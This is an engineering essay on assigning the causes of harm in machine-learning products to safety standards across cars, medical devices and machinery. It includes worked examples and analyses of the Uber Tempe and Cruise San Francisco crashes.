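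The newest addition is ISO/TS 24971-2, from June 2026, which builds on an American guidance document, AAMI TIR 34971:2023. ISO's *Medical devices* (2026) describes it as guidance on risks specific to machine learning, for use with ISO 14971. Although it is a Technical Specification, NSF's *Medical device manufacturers working with machine learning finally have an ISO-level companion* (2026) notes that it adds no new process or requirements to ISO 14971. ISO 14971 therefore still covers the risk argument.

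ISO's *Medical devices* (2025), the draft of the guidance, has annexes with examples of bias, hazards, safety-related characteristics, and autonomy. The published text excludes large language models and generative AI, so it doesn't cover a product that drafts radiology reports with a language model, though the manufacturer still has to follow ISO 14971.

A machine learning model that stops learning before sale doesn't change by itself. *ISO 14971 in the age of AI*, by the software vendor Qualio, therefore goes too far in arguing that the standard assumed devices whose behaviour doesn't change after they ship, and that machine learning breaks this assumption "by design". ISO 14971 already requires manufacturers to reconsider their risks when new information arrives, but manufacturers lacked advice on what to look for, such as a hospital's new scanner producing images unlike the training data.

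### A triage tool that misses a bleed

Suppose a hospital uses software that checks head CT scans for bleeding and moves suspected cases to the front of the radiologists' queue. Radiologists still read every scan, so if the software misses a bleed, the diagnosis should be delayed rather than missed.

The hospital takes 2,000 scans a month, and 100 of them show a bleed. The software flags 92 of those and wrongly flags 190 others. Before the hospital bought it, scans waited an hour on average. Flagged scans now wait ten minutes. But the hospital has not added radiologists, so the average over all scans is still an hour, and unflagged scans now wait about 68 minutes.

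Each month, the software gets 92 patients with a bleed a reading 50 minutes sooner and makes eight wait eight minutes longer. ISO 14971 lets a manufacturer weigh benefits against a remaining risk that it can't practicably reduce, and here the benefits seem to outweigh the risk.

It stops looking good if radiologists begin to take "not flagged" to mean "no bleed". A radiologist who reads those scans less carefully may overlook one of the eight bleeds altogether, which is far worse than an eight-minute delay. The risk file can show the two problems next to each other:

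| Cause of the missed or late diagnosis | Standard in a car | Help for the medical risk file |
|---|---|---|
| The program crashes on an unusual image file | ISO 26262 | IEC 62304 |
| The patient moved and the scan is blurred | ISO 21448, ISO/PAS 8800 | ISO/TS 24971-2 |
| The training scans contained few small bleeds | ISO/PAS 8800 | ISO/TS 24971-2 |
| An attacker alters scans on the hospital network | ISO/SAE 21434 | IEC 81001-5-1, on the security of health software |
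| Radiologists trust the software too much | ISO 21448 | IEC 62366-1, on usability |

The manufacturer should avoid closing the first four entries by noting that a radiologist reads every scan, because the fifth entry is a reason to doubt that safeguard. Keeping all five entries in one file makes the conflict easy to spot, but someone still has to look for it.

### Updates that the FDA approves in advance

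Suppose the manufacturer wants to retrain the software because it misses small bleeds. In the United States, a change that could significantly affect a device's safety or effectiveness normally needs a new submission to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA). A predetermined change control plan avoids this for changes that the FDA has reviewed in advance. Congress provided for such plans in December 2022, and the FDA issued final guidance for AI-enabled software two years later. A plan has three parts:

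1. A description of the planned modifications, such as retraining on scans from new scanner models.
2. A protocol for making them, covering data, retraining, tests with acceptance criteria, and the release of updates.
3. An assessment of their benefits and risks, including how several changes might affect one another.

The manufacturer can't use the plan to turn the triage tool into a diagnostic one, because the modified device has to keep its intended use. If a new version fails the agreed tests, the manufacturer can't release it under the plan.

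A manufacturer's acceptance criterion might be that the detection rate for small bleeds won't fall by more than two percentage points. If the test set contains only 50 small bleeds, each one counts for two points, so one more missed bleed could use up the whole allowance. The test also gets easier to pass each time developers use the same scans to choose between versions. A good protocol therefore sets a minimum number of cases for each important group and reserves fresh scans for later updates.

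A change control plan gives regulatory permission but doesn't replace the risk argument, so the manufacturer still has to update its ISO 14971 risk management file for every new version. Aviation has nothing as convenient for learned models yet, since EASA expects each update to go through a controlled and documented change process.

### Machinery: risk assessment and control reliability

A machine builder starts with ISO 12100. The builder defines what the machine is for and where it will work, then identifies the hazards and estimates the risks. The builder must then reduce the risks in a fixed order, first by changing the design, then by adding safeguards, and last by providing warnings and instructions. For example, a robot too weak to hurt anyone is better than a strong one behind a fence, and a fence is better than a warning sign.

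ISO 13849-1 applies where a safeguard depends on the control system. The builder determines a required performance level, from a (lowest) to e, based on the severity of injury, the exposure to the hazard and the chance of avoiding it. At level d, which is common for robots, dangerous hardware failures must average less than one per million hours. The standard also has requirements for the structure of the controls and for avoiding systematic errors.

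ISO/TR 22100-5 explains how to consider machine learning in the ISO 12100 risk assessment, as long as the machine stays within specified limits. It would suit a network that chooses how a robot grips a part. It doesn't help with a network that protects people, because its scope excludes safety systems that use AI, such as safety-related sensors. It is also a Technical Report, so it can't set requirements.

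ISO 10218-1 covers the robot, and ISO 10218-2 covers the finished application in which it works. The 2025 editions state the functional safety requirements more explicitly and add cybersecurity where it affects safety. Part 2 now includes the earlier specification on people and robots sharing a workspace. Neither part sets an accuracy requirement for a machine learning model that detects people.

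### A robot arm that watches for people

Suppose a neural network uses camera images to track the people around a robot arm, and the controller stops the arm when someone comes within two metres. ISO 10218-2 allows this protection, called speed and separation monitoring, if the distance is large enough for the arm to stop in time.

A worker walks towards the arm at 1.6 metres per second while the arm moves towards the worker at 1 metre per second. The system takes 0.2 seconds to react, and the arm then travels another 0.2 metres in the 0.4 seconds it needs to stop. In those 0.6 seconds, the worker covers 0.96 metres and the arm 0.4 metres. If they started 2 metres apart, 0.64 metres remain for measurement errors and outstretched hands.

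If the network fails to detect the worker, the gap closes by 0.26 metres every tenth of a second. The margin is gone after a quarter of a second, and the arm hits the worker at full speed after less than 0.8 seconds.

The builder could install two cameras and two computers and meet performance level d for the hardware. But if both computers run the same network, both may miss a worker who is crouching behind a pallet. If this happens in one approach in 10,000, and people approach the arm 20 times an hour, the protection fails once every 500 hours on average. That is 2,000 times the limit for hardware failures at level d. The hardware calculation doesn't count these failures, because no component has broken.

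ISO 12100 requires the builder to deal with this risk, so the risk falls under that standard by default, but it gives no method for showing that a trained detector is good enough. IEC TS 62998-1, on safety-related sensors that protect people, comes closer because it covers how well a sensor detects people in its surroundings. ISO/IEC TS 22440 should eventually add requirements for AI in safety functions.

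As adopted in 2023, the EU Machinery Regulation requires third-party assessment of safety components with "self-evolving behaviour" based on machine learning. This is separate from the AI requirements that the Commission still has to write for machinery. It is debatable whether the assessment requirement covers a network that stopped learning before sale, so the builder should ask a notified body early.

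The simplest solution is to stop relying on the network for safety. A conventional safety-rated laser scanner can stop the arm, while the network slows it down earlier so that full stops are rare. The arm then has to operate within the scanner's distances, which takes up floor space and limits its speed. If the builder later uses the network's output to let the arm run faster near people, workers depend on the network again, and the builder has to redo the safety argument.

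### One file or several documents?

The car industry separates malfunctions from functional insufficiencies, while the medical sector puts both in one risk management file. This is partly because medical devices vary more than cars. ISO 14971 has to work for syringes, implants and scanners, and a syringe maker has no use for a standard on triggering conditions. Cars are similar enough for a committee to write detailed requirements for each kind of cause.

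Those details are the main advantage of separate documents. ISO 21448 requires a carmaker to search for unknown hazardous scenarios, and ISO/PAS 8800 requires it to check whether the test images are independent of the training images. A medical team could write "algorithm misses a bleed" in its risk file, name the radiologist as the safeguard and do no further analysis. A good assessor would object, but ISO 14971 doesn't prescribe that search or check. Separate documents also stop a low hardware failure rate from distracting attention from poor performance, as it could with the robot arm.

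Dividing risks by cause creates problems for carmakers where the causes overlap. Teams have to agree on whether a tilted camera is a malfunction, and they can all miss combined causes, such as a cracked, wet lens. Each team may also use the whole risk allowance for its own cause. Medical device manufacturers don't have to settle such disputes before starting work, and they have to judge the remaining risks together. Their existing process also covers new technology from the first day, whereas the car industry had no AI safety standard of its own until December 2024.

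For a product with a learned component, the car industry's division is the safer starting point, because overlooking a weakness in the network is more dangerous than a dispute over which standard covers it. A medical manufacturer can get most of the benefit with little extra work by adding a "cause" column to its risk file and using the methods of ISO 21448 and ISO/PAS 8800 for risks that arise without a malfunction. A carmaker can adopt the medical sector's practice of judging all the remaining risks in one place.

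The table shows which document covers each cause in each of the four sectors. Two of the aviation entries are not described above. The DO-326 series covers the security of aircraft systems, and certification rule 25.1302 covers crew errors on large aeroplanes.

| Cause | Cars | Aircraft | Medical devices | Machinery |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random hardware fault | ISO 26262 | ARP4754B and ARP4761A, with DO-254 for the design of the electronics | ISO 14971 | ISO 13849-1 |
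| Programming error | ISO 26262 | DO-178C | ISO 14971, with IEC 62304 | ISO 13849-1 |
| Inadequate specification or performance | ISO 21448 | ARP4754B | ISO 14971 | ISO 12100 |
| Weakness in learned behaviour | ISO/PAS 8800 | ED-324 once published, up to DAL C; until then, project-specific agreements | ISO 14971, with guidance in ISO/TS 24971-2 | ISO 12100, with guidance in ISO/TR 22100-5 except for safety functions |
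| Attack | ISO/SAE 21434 | DO-326 series | ISO 14971, with IEC 81001-5-1 | ISO 10218, for robots |
| Foreseeable misuse or human error | ISO 21448 | Rule 25.1302 | ISO 14971, with IEC 62366-1 | ISO 12100 |

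## Check the map for missing and duplicate owners

An allocation can assign every cause of harm to a standard and still leave some causes with nobody working on them. A full table shows only that somebody filled in every cell. The auditor should be someone who didn't draw it up. For each cause, they should ask for the "shall" sentence that covers it, the name of the person who accepted it, and the evidence behind each assumption. Four kinds of fault turn up this way:

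| Fault | Sign | Example in the braking car |
|---|---|---|
| No owner | The owner field is empty, or names a department instead of a document | A driver steers at a friend to show off the emergency braking, a kind of abuse that neither ISO 21448 nor ISO/SAE 21434 covers |
| Two owners that rely on each other | Each team's documents exclude the cause and name the other team | The ISO 26262 team treats a tilted camera as poor performance, and the ISO 21448 team treats it as a fault |
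| An owner that offers only guidance | Nobody can point to a "shall" sentence | The team cites TR 5469 for the network's robustness to changes in lighting |
| An unverified assumption | No test or claim elsewhere matches it | The ISO 21448 analysis assumes that drivers react to a warning within two seconds, but nobody has measured this |

It is acceptable for two standards to cover the same cause. The sticker that looks like a pedestrian needed both a safety argument and a security argument, each with its own evidence. Overlap becomes a problem when each team assumes the other is handling the cause. The quickest check is to compare the teams' exclusions.

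People who know an allocation well tend to find the gaps they already suspected. Real accidents test the allocation better because nobody chose them to fit it.

### Tempe, March 2018

In March 2018, an Uber test car killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road at night in Tempe, Arizona. The car was a Volvo with Uber's own automated driving system, and an employee sat behind the wheel to take over in an emergency. The NTSB, the independent US agency that investigates transport accidents, reported on the crash in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

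The radar detected the woman 5.6 seconds before impact. The system classified her at various times as a vehicle, an unknown object and a bicycle, but never as a pedestrian. Each time the classification changed, the software discarded her earlier positions, so it couldn't detect that she was crossing. The design also did not account for people crossing away from a crosswalk.

The system detected an imminent collision 1.2 seconds before impact. It then delayed braking for one second, as Uber had designed it to do because of false alarms. By then the permitted braking could not prevent the crash, and the design didn't allow hard braking just to make a crash less severe. The car sounded an alert, planned a gentle slowdown and hit her at 63 km/h. The operator had been streaming a television show on a phone and looked up about a second before impact.

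The driving system reported no sensor or system failures, so the causes lie almost entirely outside the part of the map that ISO 26262 covers best:

| Contributing cause | Owner in March 2018 | Owner now, for a production car |
|---|---|---|
| The design didn't allow for people crossing away from a crosswalk | None | ISO 21448 |
| The classification kept changing, and each change erased the tracking history | None | ISO 21448, with ISO/PAS 8800 for a learned classifier |
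| The software delayed braking and never braked hard just to reduce the impact | None | ISO 21448 |
| Uber switched off Volvo's emergency braking without fully replacing it | None | ISO/TS 5083 or UL 4600, for the whole vehicle |
| The operator was watching a phone | SAE J3018 (guidance) | ISO 21448, if a driver has to supervise |
| The company had no safety department or safety plan | ISO 26262, in part | ISO 26262 and UL 4600, in part |

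The first version of ISO 21448 wasn't published until January 2019, and UL 4600 was still going through approval when the investigation ended. SAE J3018, published in 2015, contained guidelines for road tests, including operator training and oversight.

The last column applies only to production cars, because ISO/PAS 8800, like ISO 26262, covers systems in series-production vehicles. A company testing a prototype today could argue that neither standard applies. The NTSB also didn't expect UL 4600 to give comprehensive guidance on testing. The owner for road tests therefore still offers only guidance, unless the local authority sets its own conditions. Arizona had set almost none for cars with an operator on board.

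Related causes also need checking together, because a team that reviews only one can miss most of the possible improvement. Besides the one-second delay, Uber had capped the rate at which braking could increase at 5 m/s³. At that rate, the car needed 1.4 seconds to reach its maximum permitted braking of 7 m/s², but it had only 1.2 seconds and about 22 metres left. Removing the delay alone would have cut the impact speed from 63 km/h to roughly 56 km/h. Also raising the cap to 20 m/s³, as Uber did afterwards, would have cut it to about 37 km/h.

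The NTSB named the distracted operator as the probable cause and traced the contributing failures at Uber to its inadequate safety culture. An allocation audit would put more weight on the unverified assumption that operators were watching the road. The design relied on them to handle the most serious emergencies, but Uber rarely checked the recordings from the cameras pointed at them. Between April 2017 and February 2018, even these infrequent checks found 18 operators breaking the phone rules. During that period, Uber also went from two operators per car to one. Either fact should have led Uber to re-examine the assumption.

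Volvo's own emergency braking might have helped. In Volvo's simulations, which assumed ideal sensors, it avoided the collision in 17 of 20 variations and cut the impact speed to below 16 km/h in the other three. Uber had switched off Volvo's system because its radar used the same frequencies as Uber's and the brake controller had no rule for choosing between the two systems' commands. Uber solved both problems after the crash.

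### San Francisco, October 2023

By October 2023, ISO 21448 and UL 4600 both existed. That month in San Francisco, a human-driven Nissan hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless taxi operated by Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary. The taxi hit her at about 30 km/h, ran over her and stopped. A twentieth of a second later, it started to pull over and dragged her about six metres. She survived with severe injuries.

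The evidence is less independent than for Tempe. The law firm Quinn Emanuel investigated how Cruise dealt with regulators, and the engineering firm Exponent analysed the technical causes. Smith (2024) points out that Quinn Emanuel's clients included Cruise and General Motors. The firm's report, which Cruise (2024) filed with a California regulator, draws on 88 interviews and more than 205,000 documents but does not assess the safety of the cars or the company's safety processes. Koopman (2024), in *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash*, combined the two firms' findings into one timeline and recommended treating both reports as the most favourable account Cruise could give.

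Even on that account, the taxi performed badly. According to Koopman, it had predicted paths for the Nissan and the pedestrian that were consistent with a collision, but its software didn't account for the possibility that they might hit each other. It then lost track of her. The taxi would have avoided hitting her if it had braked when she entered its lane, but it braked about half a second later. According to Fox Business' *Analysis reveals how GM's Cruise robotaxi struck and dragged pedestrian 20 feet*, the taxi drove on because it failed to detect where she was, misjudged which part of the car had hit her, and was wrong about its own position.

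| Contributing cause | Owner in October 2023 | Owner now |
|---|---|---|
| The software didn't consider a collision between two other road users | ISO 21448 | ISO 21448 |
| The taxi lost track of the pedestrian | ISO 21448 | ISO 21448, with ISO/PAS 8800 for learned parts |
| It classified the run-over as a side impact | ISO 21448 | ISO 21448 |
| A mapping error contributed to the decision to move | ISO 26262 or ISO 21448 | ISO 26262 or ISO 21448 |
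| It moved before remote staff could assess the scene | UL 4600, for the whole vehicle | ISO/TS 5083 or UL 4600 |
| Remote staff and the crisis team didn't share what they knew | UL 4600, in part | ISO/TS 5083, in part |

The mapping error is the best candidate for a cause with two owners, each relying on the other to handle it. Exponent acknowledged the error but found no hardware or software failure. An ISO 26262 team could therefore leave wrong map data to the ISO 21448 team, which could reasonably call it a data fault and send it back. The published accounts don't show whether this happened at Cruise. A carmaker can prevent this handoff, as with a tilted camera, by specifying the largest error that the design allows.

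Most of the technical causes already had an owner in 2023, which shows the limits of the map. A company can use it to see who should have examined the scenario of a pedestrian under the car, but it doesn't ensure that anyone thinks of that scenario.

### Causes that still have a weak owner

NTSB notes that the US road safety regulator listed behaviour after a collision among 12 safety topics for developers in 2017, but that its guidance was voluntary and short on detail. Many designs rely on a "minimal risk condition", a stable stop that a car should reach when it can't continue. The Cruise taxi was trying to reach this condition when it dragged a woman along the road. Koopman points out that the risk doesn't have to be minimal, despite the name, and that SAE J3016, which defines the term, disclaims any safety scope. A safety case that treats reaching this condition as proof of safety therefore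 contains an unverified assumption.

A better requirement would keep the car where it is after a collision until the system or a remote employee has located everyone who was nearby. Stopped taxis block traffic and ambulances, and Cruise had already drawn criticism for that. But its remote staff connected within five seconds of the impact, so a short wait would have caused very little disruption.

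**Remote operations.** ISO 21448 covers cars that people assist remotely, but a technical analysis of the car can easily leave out what those people do after a crash. Cruise's remote contractors in Arizona saw and heard the crash, yet twenty minutes later the company still classed it as minor. Its crisis team did not establish that the taxi had dragged the woman until 3:45 the next morning, more than six hours after the crash. Koopman found no sign that Cruise or its contractors had called the emergency services, though a bystander did. ISO/TS 5083 is the closest owner because it covers the organisation of a robotaxi service, but it exempts systems already in development when it came out.

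**Safety culture.** Part 2 of ISO 26262 requires a company to foster a safety culture, but only in support of functional safety. UN Regulation No. 185 will require an audited safety management system, though not in the United States. Policies are weak evidence of culture. Uber, for example, had rules on phones and drug tests but enforced them only sporadically. An auditor learns more by tracing how bad news moved through the company. Before Cruise's first meetings with regulators, more than 100 of its employees knew that one of its cars had dragged a pedestrian. Cruise leaders later acknowledged that they hadn't explicitly explained this in those meetings.

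### When AI writes the braking logic

The braking logic in the example car is ordinary hand-written software. If an AI coding assistant writes it instead, the car contains no additional AI, but an error by the assistant can still kill someone. The four relevant documents treat such tools very differently:

| Document | Position on AI tools | Force |
|---|---|---|
| ISO 26262 | Covers software tools in general, according to what their errors could do | Requirements |
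| TR 5469 | Has two usage levels, B1 and B2, for AI used only in development | Description only |
| TS 22440 | Applies to all types of AI technology unless it specifies otherwise | Still in draft |
| ISO/PAS 8800 | Gives no specific guidelines for tools that use AI | Requirements, but not for this |

ISO/PAS 8800 has no specific rules for a network that builds software. This gap is easy to miss because clause 15 is about confidence in tools, but it covers the tools that build a network, such as training libraries. The introduction has the same limit. There, ISO matches the document to TR 5469's usage levels A1, A2 and C, and leaves out both levels for development tools.

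The owner is therefore ISO 26262. Part 8 classifies the tool by whether an error in it could introduce a fault into the product or hide one, and by how likely the rest of the process is to catch the error. If the process is very likely to catch it, the tool gets the lowest tool confidence level, TCL1, and needs no qualification. Otherwise, the tool can get TCL3. For a TCL3 tool at ASIL C, the standard highly recommends either validating the tool or using one that its maker developed to a safety standard.

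Suppose the specification tells the braking logic to ignore detections that last less than three images, and the assistant takes this to mean three seconds. At ten images a second, the car starts braking 2.7 seconds too late. A test written by an engineer would catch this. If the assistant also writes the tests, it may make the same mistake in them, and the code will pass. The company may have rated the code generator TCL1 because tests would catch its errors, and the test generator TCL1 because the code would be right, so each rating relies on the other. Either the code or the tests must come from another source, such as an engineer who works directly from the specification.

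Some safety engineers doubt that generated code can comply with safety standards. *AI Hallucination Cases* (Ellims, 2025) replies to a mailing-list message in which Peter Ladkin, a system safety specialist, gives "no" as the quick answer for IEC 61508, DO-178C and ISO 26262. Ladkin notes that the software part of IEC 61508 alone has more than 50 documentation requirements, and that nobody would rely on a language model's statement that it had met them. He describes TS 22440 as covering the use of "encapsulated" neural networks in critical systems, which is a different subject from using a language model to write conventional code.

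The objection works against a company that accepts the assistant's output without review, but it is weaker against one whose engineers review the code, trace it to requirements and take responsibility for the documents. An assistant could also produce a proof that the code matches its specification. A small conventional program could check that proof, and confidence would then depend on the checker. But the proof wouldn't show that the specification omitted wet roads, so the ISO 21448 argument would be as necessary as before.

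Carmakers also have a legal reason to keep these records. Ellims points out that the UN brake regulations require manufacturers to make specific documents available to the approval authority, and that these closely match the ones ISO 26262 requires.

### Pretrained models and end-to-end networks

Many developers don't train a network from scratch. They take a large model that another company has trained on general images and adjust it with their own data, which engineers call fine-tuning. The evidence about the data is then split between two companies:

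| Claim | Who can support it | What the carmaker can do without the supplier |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody poisoned the original training data | The supplier | Search for inputs that trigger errors, and record that the claim itself has no support |
| The test images played no part in training | Both companies | Record new test images after the supplier has released the model |
| The fine-tuning images include enough children at dusk | The carmaker | Count them, and test whether more images reduce misses |
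| The finished network meets its limit on missed pedestrians | The carmaker | Test the finished network |

The second row matters most if the carmaker tests on public images, because the supplier may have collected the same images from the internet. The carmaker can avoid this overlap cheaply by testing on new recordings.

A supplier's test results are of little use after fine-tuning. Ullrich and colleagues explain that fine-tuning changes the model's weights, so earlier proofs and validations no longer apply. But records of the original data remain valid, because fine-tuning doesn't change where the images came from. A carmaker negotiating with a supplier should therefore ask for data records before benchmark scores.

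ISO/PAS 8800 does not cover the development of AI elements that are outside the vehicle. Once a supplier's general-purpose model is installed, its weights are part of the car, so the carmaker can't argue that this exclusion exempts the model, even if the supplier might.

Updates are a further problem when the supplier hosts the model. Lee, Zhu and colleagues (2026) warn in *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* that third parties can change such models outside the system owner's control, so the owner can't freeze the version it assessed. The braking network is less exposed to this because it runs in the car. But if a remote assistance centre uses a hosted model to summarise crash videos, the tool's behaviour could change from one day to the next.

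An end-to-end network turns camera images directly into a braking command, so it has no boundary between the pedestrian detector and the braking logic. The requirement to detect a pedestrian in three of the last five images then has no obvious component to apply to. Some of these networks also output pedestrian detections, but a good detection score doesn't show that the braking command depends on them.

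The allocation also changes with an end-to-end network. In a conventional design, a specification that sets braking to start too late for wet roads falls under ISO 21448. An end-to-end network learns when to brake from examples rather than from a specification, so the cause of late braking, perhaps too few examples of wet roads, falls under ISO/PAS 8800. Ullrich and colleagues describe this shift in general terms, saying that assumptions engineers used to state explicitly are now embedded in the architecture and the training data.

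The boundary is safest around whatever the team can specify and test separately. For an end-to-end braking network, that may be the whole path from the images to the command, and the limit of one failure in 1,000 pedestrians would then apply to the command. An independent conventional limiter can remain a separate component under ISO 26262. An annex of ISO/PAS 8800 deals with identifying software units inside systems based on neural networks, but engineers may not be able to test each of those units alone.

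*A Scalable Framework for Safety Assurance of Self-Driving Vehicles*, by researchers at the University of Warwick and the driving-software company Wayve, avoids the problem by dividing the argument into three development phases: requirements, testing and the period after release. Each phase is then divided into people, machines, methods, materials, measurement and environment. This works without internal component boundaries and is a good way to look for missing evidence, but it doesn't show which standard covers a cause, so a carmaker would still need the allocation.

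### One standard or several?

The crashes are a stronger argument for merging the standards than the duplicated work that *Safety integrity framework for automated driving* objects to. In Tempe, the changing classification, delayed braking, disabled Volvo system and distracted operator were dangerous mainly in combination. A single standard with one list of hazards and one limit on risk would make it harder for each team to assume that another safeguard would work. End-to-end networks strengthen the argument because they remove some of the boundaries that separate standards rely on.

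ISO's road-vehicle committee has kept the documents separate because malfunctions and functional insufficiencies need different measures. Separate documents also let a brake-controller supplier follow ISO 26262 without reading requirements for image labels. The committee can revise its AI document every few years without reopening hardware requirements that hardly change.

*A Scalable Framework for Safety Assurance of Self-Driving Vehicles* describes ISO/TS 5083 as an overarching standard that builds on the others. This middle course is the best option for now, provided that the person responsible for the whole vehicle can reject a team's argument. A merged standard would remove some disputes over ownership, but it would take years to write, and makers of products with end-to-end networks need to assign ownership now. They should merge the analysis of specification errors and training data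 themselves, and record both standards for each affected cause.

### The allocation record

Each cause needs a record of about one page. This one is for the braking car, with invented details:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Cause and hazard | The network misses a child at dusk, and the car doesn't brake |
| Owner | ISO/PAS 8800, supported by ISO 21448 |
| Edition used | ISO/PAS 8800:2024 and ISO 21448:2022 |
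| Evidence | 6,000 test approaches with children at dusk and no failures, all recorded after the supplier released the pretrained model |
| Assumptions, and who verifies them | At least 30% of the child is visible (ISO 21448 team, from road recordings). The driver is watching the road (human-factors team, from a trial with 200 drivers) |
| Responsible person | The engineer who accepted the cause, by name |
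| Review date | 1 June 2027 |
| Reopen if | Anyone retrains the network or changes the camera, the supplier reports a problem with its data, an assumption fails, or ISO publishes a new edition |

The assumptions field should get the most space. An assumption such as "the driver is watching the road" would be worthless without the trial that tested it listed alongside. If a trial found one driver in five looking at a phone, the record should be reopened at once.

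The edition of a standard matters because a new one can move a cause from one owner to another. When engineers reopen a record, they often only have to compare the old and new scope clauses and note that nothing relevant has changed, rather than repeat every test.

Old versions of the allocation records are worth keeping. Lee and colleagues propose a registry that preserves validated safety cases so that oversight bodies can trace changes between versions, and a carmaker can do the same with its records. After a crash, investigators will want to know what the company assumed when it released that car, and they can't find that in a record that someone has since overwritten.
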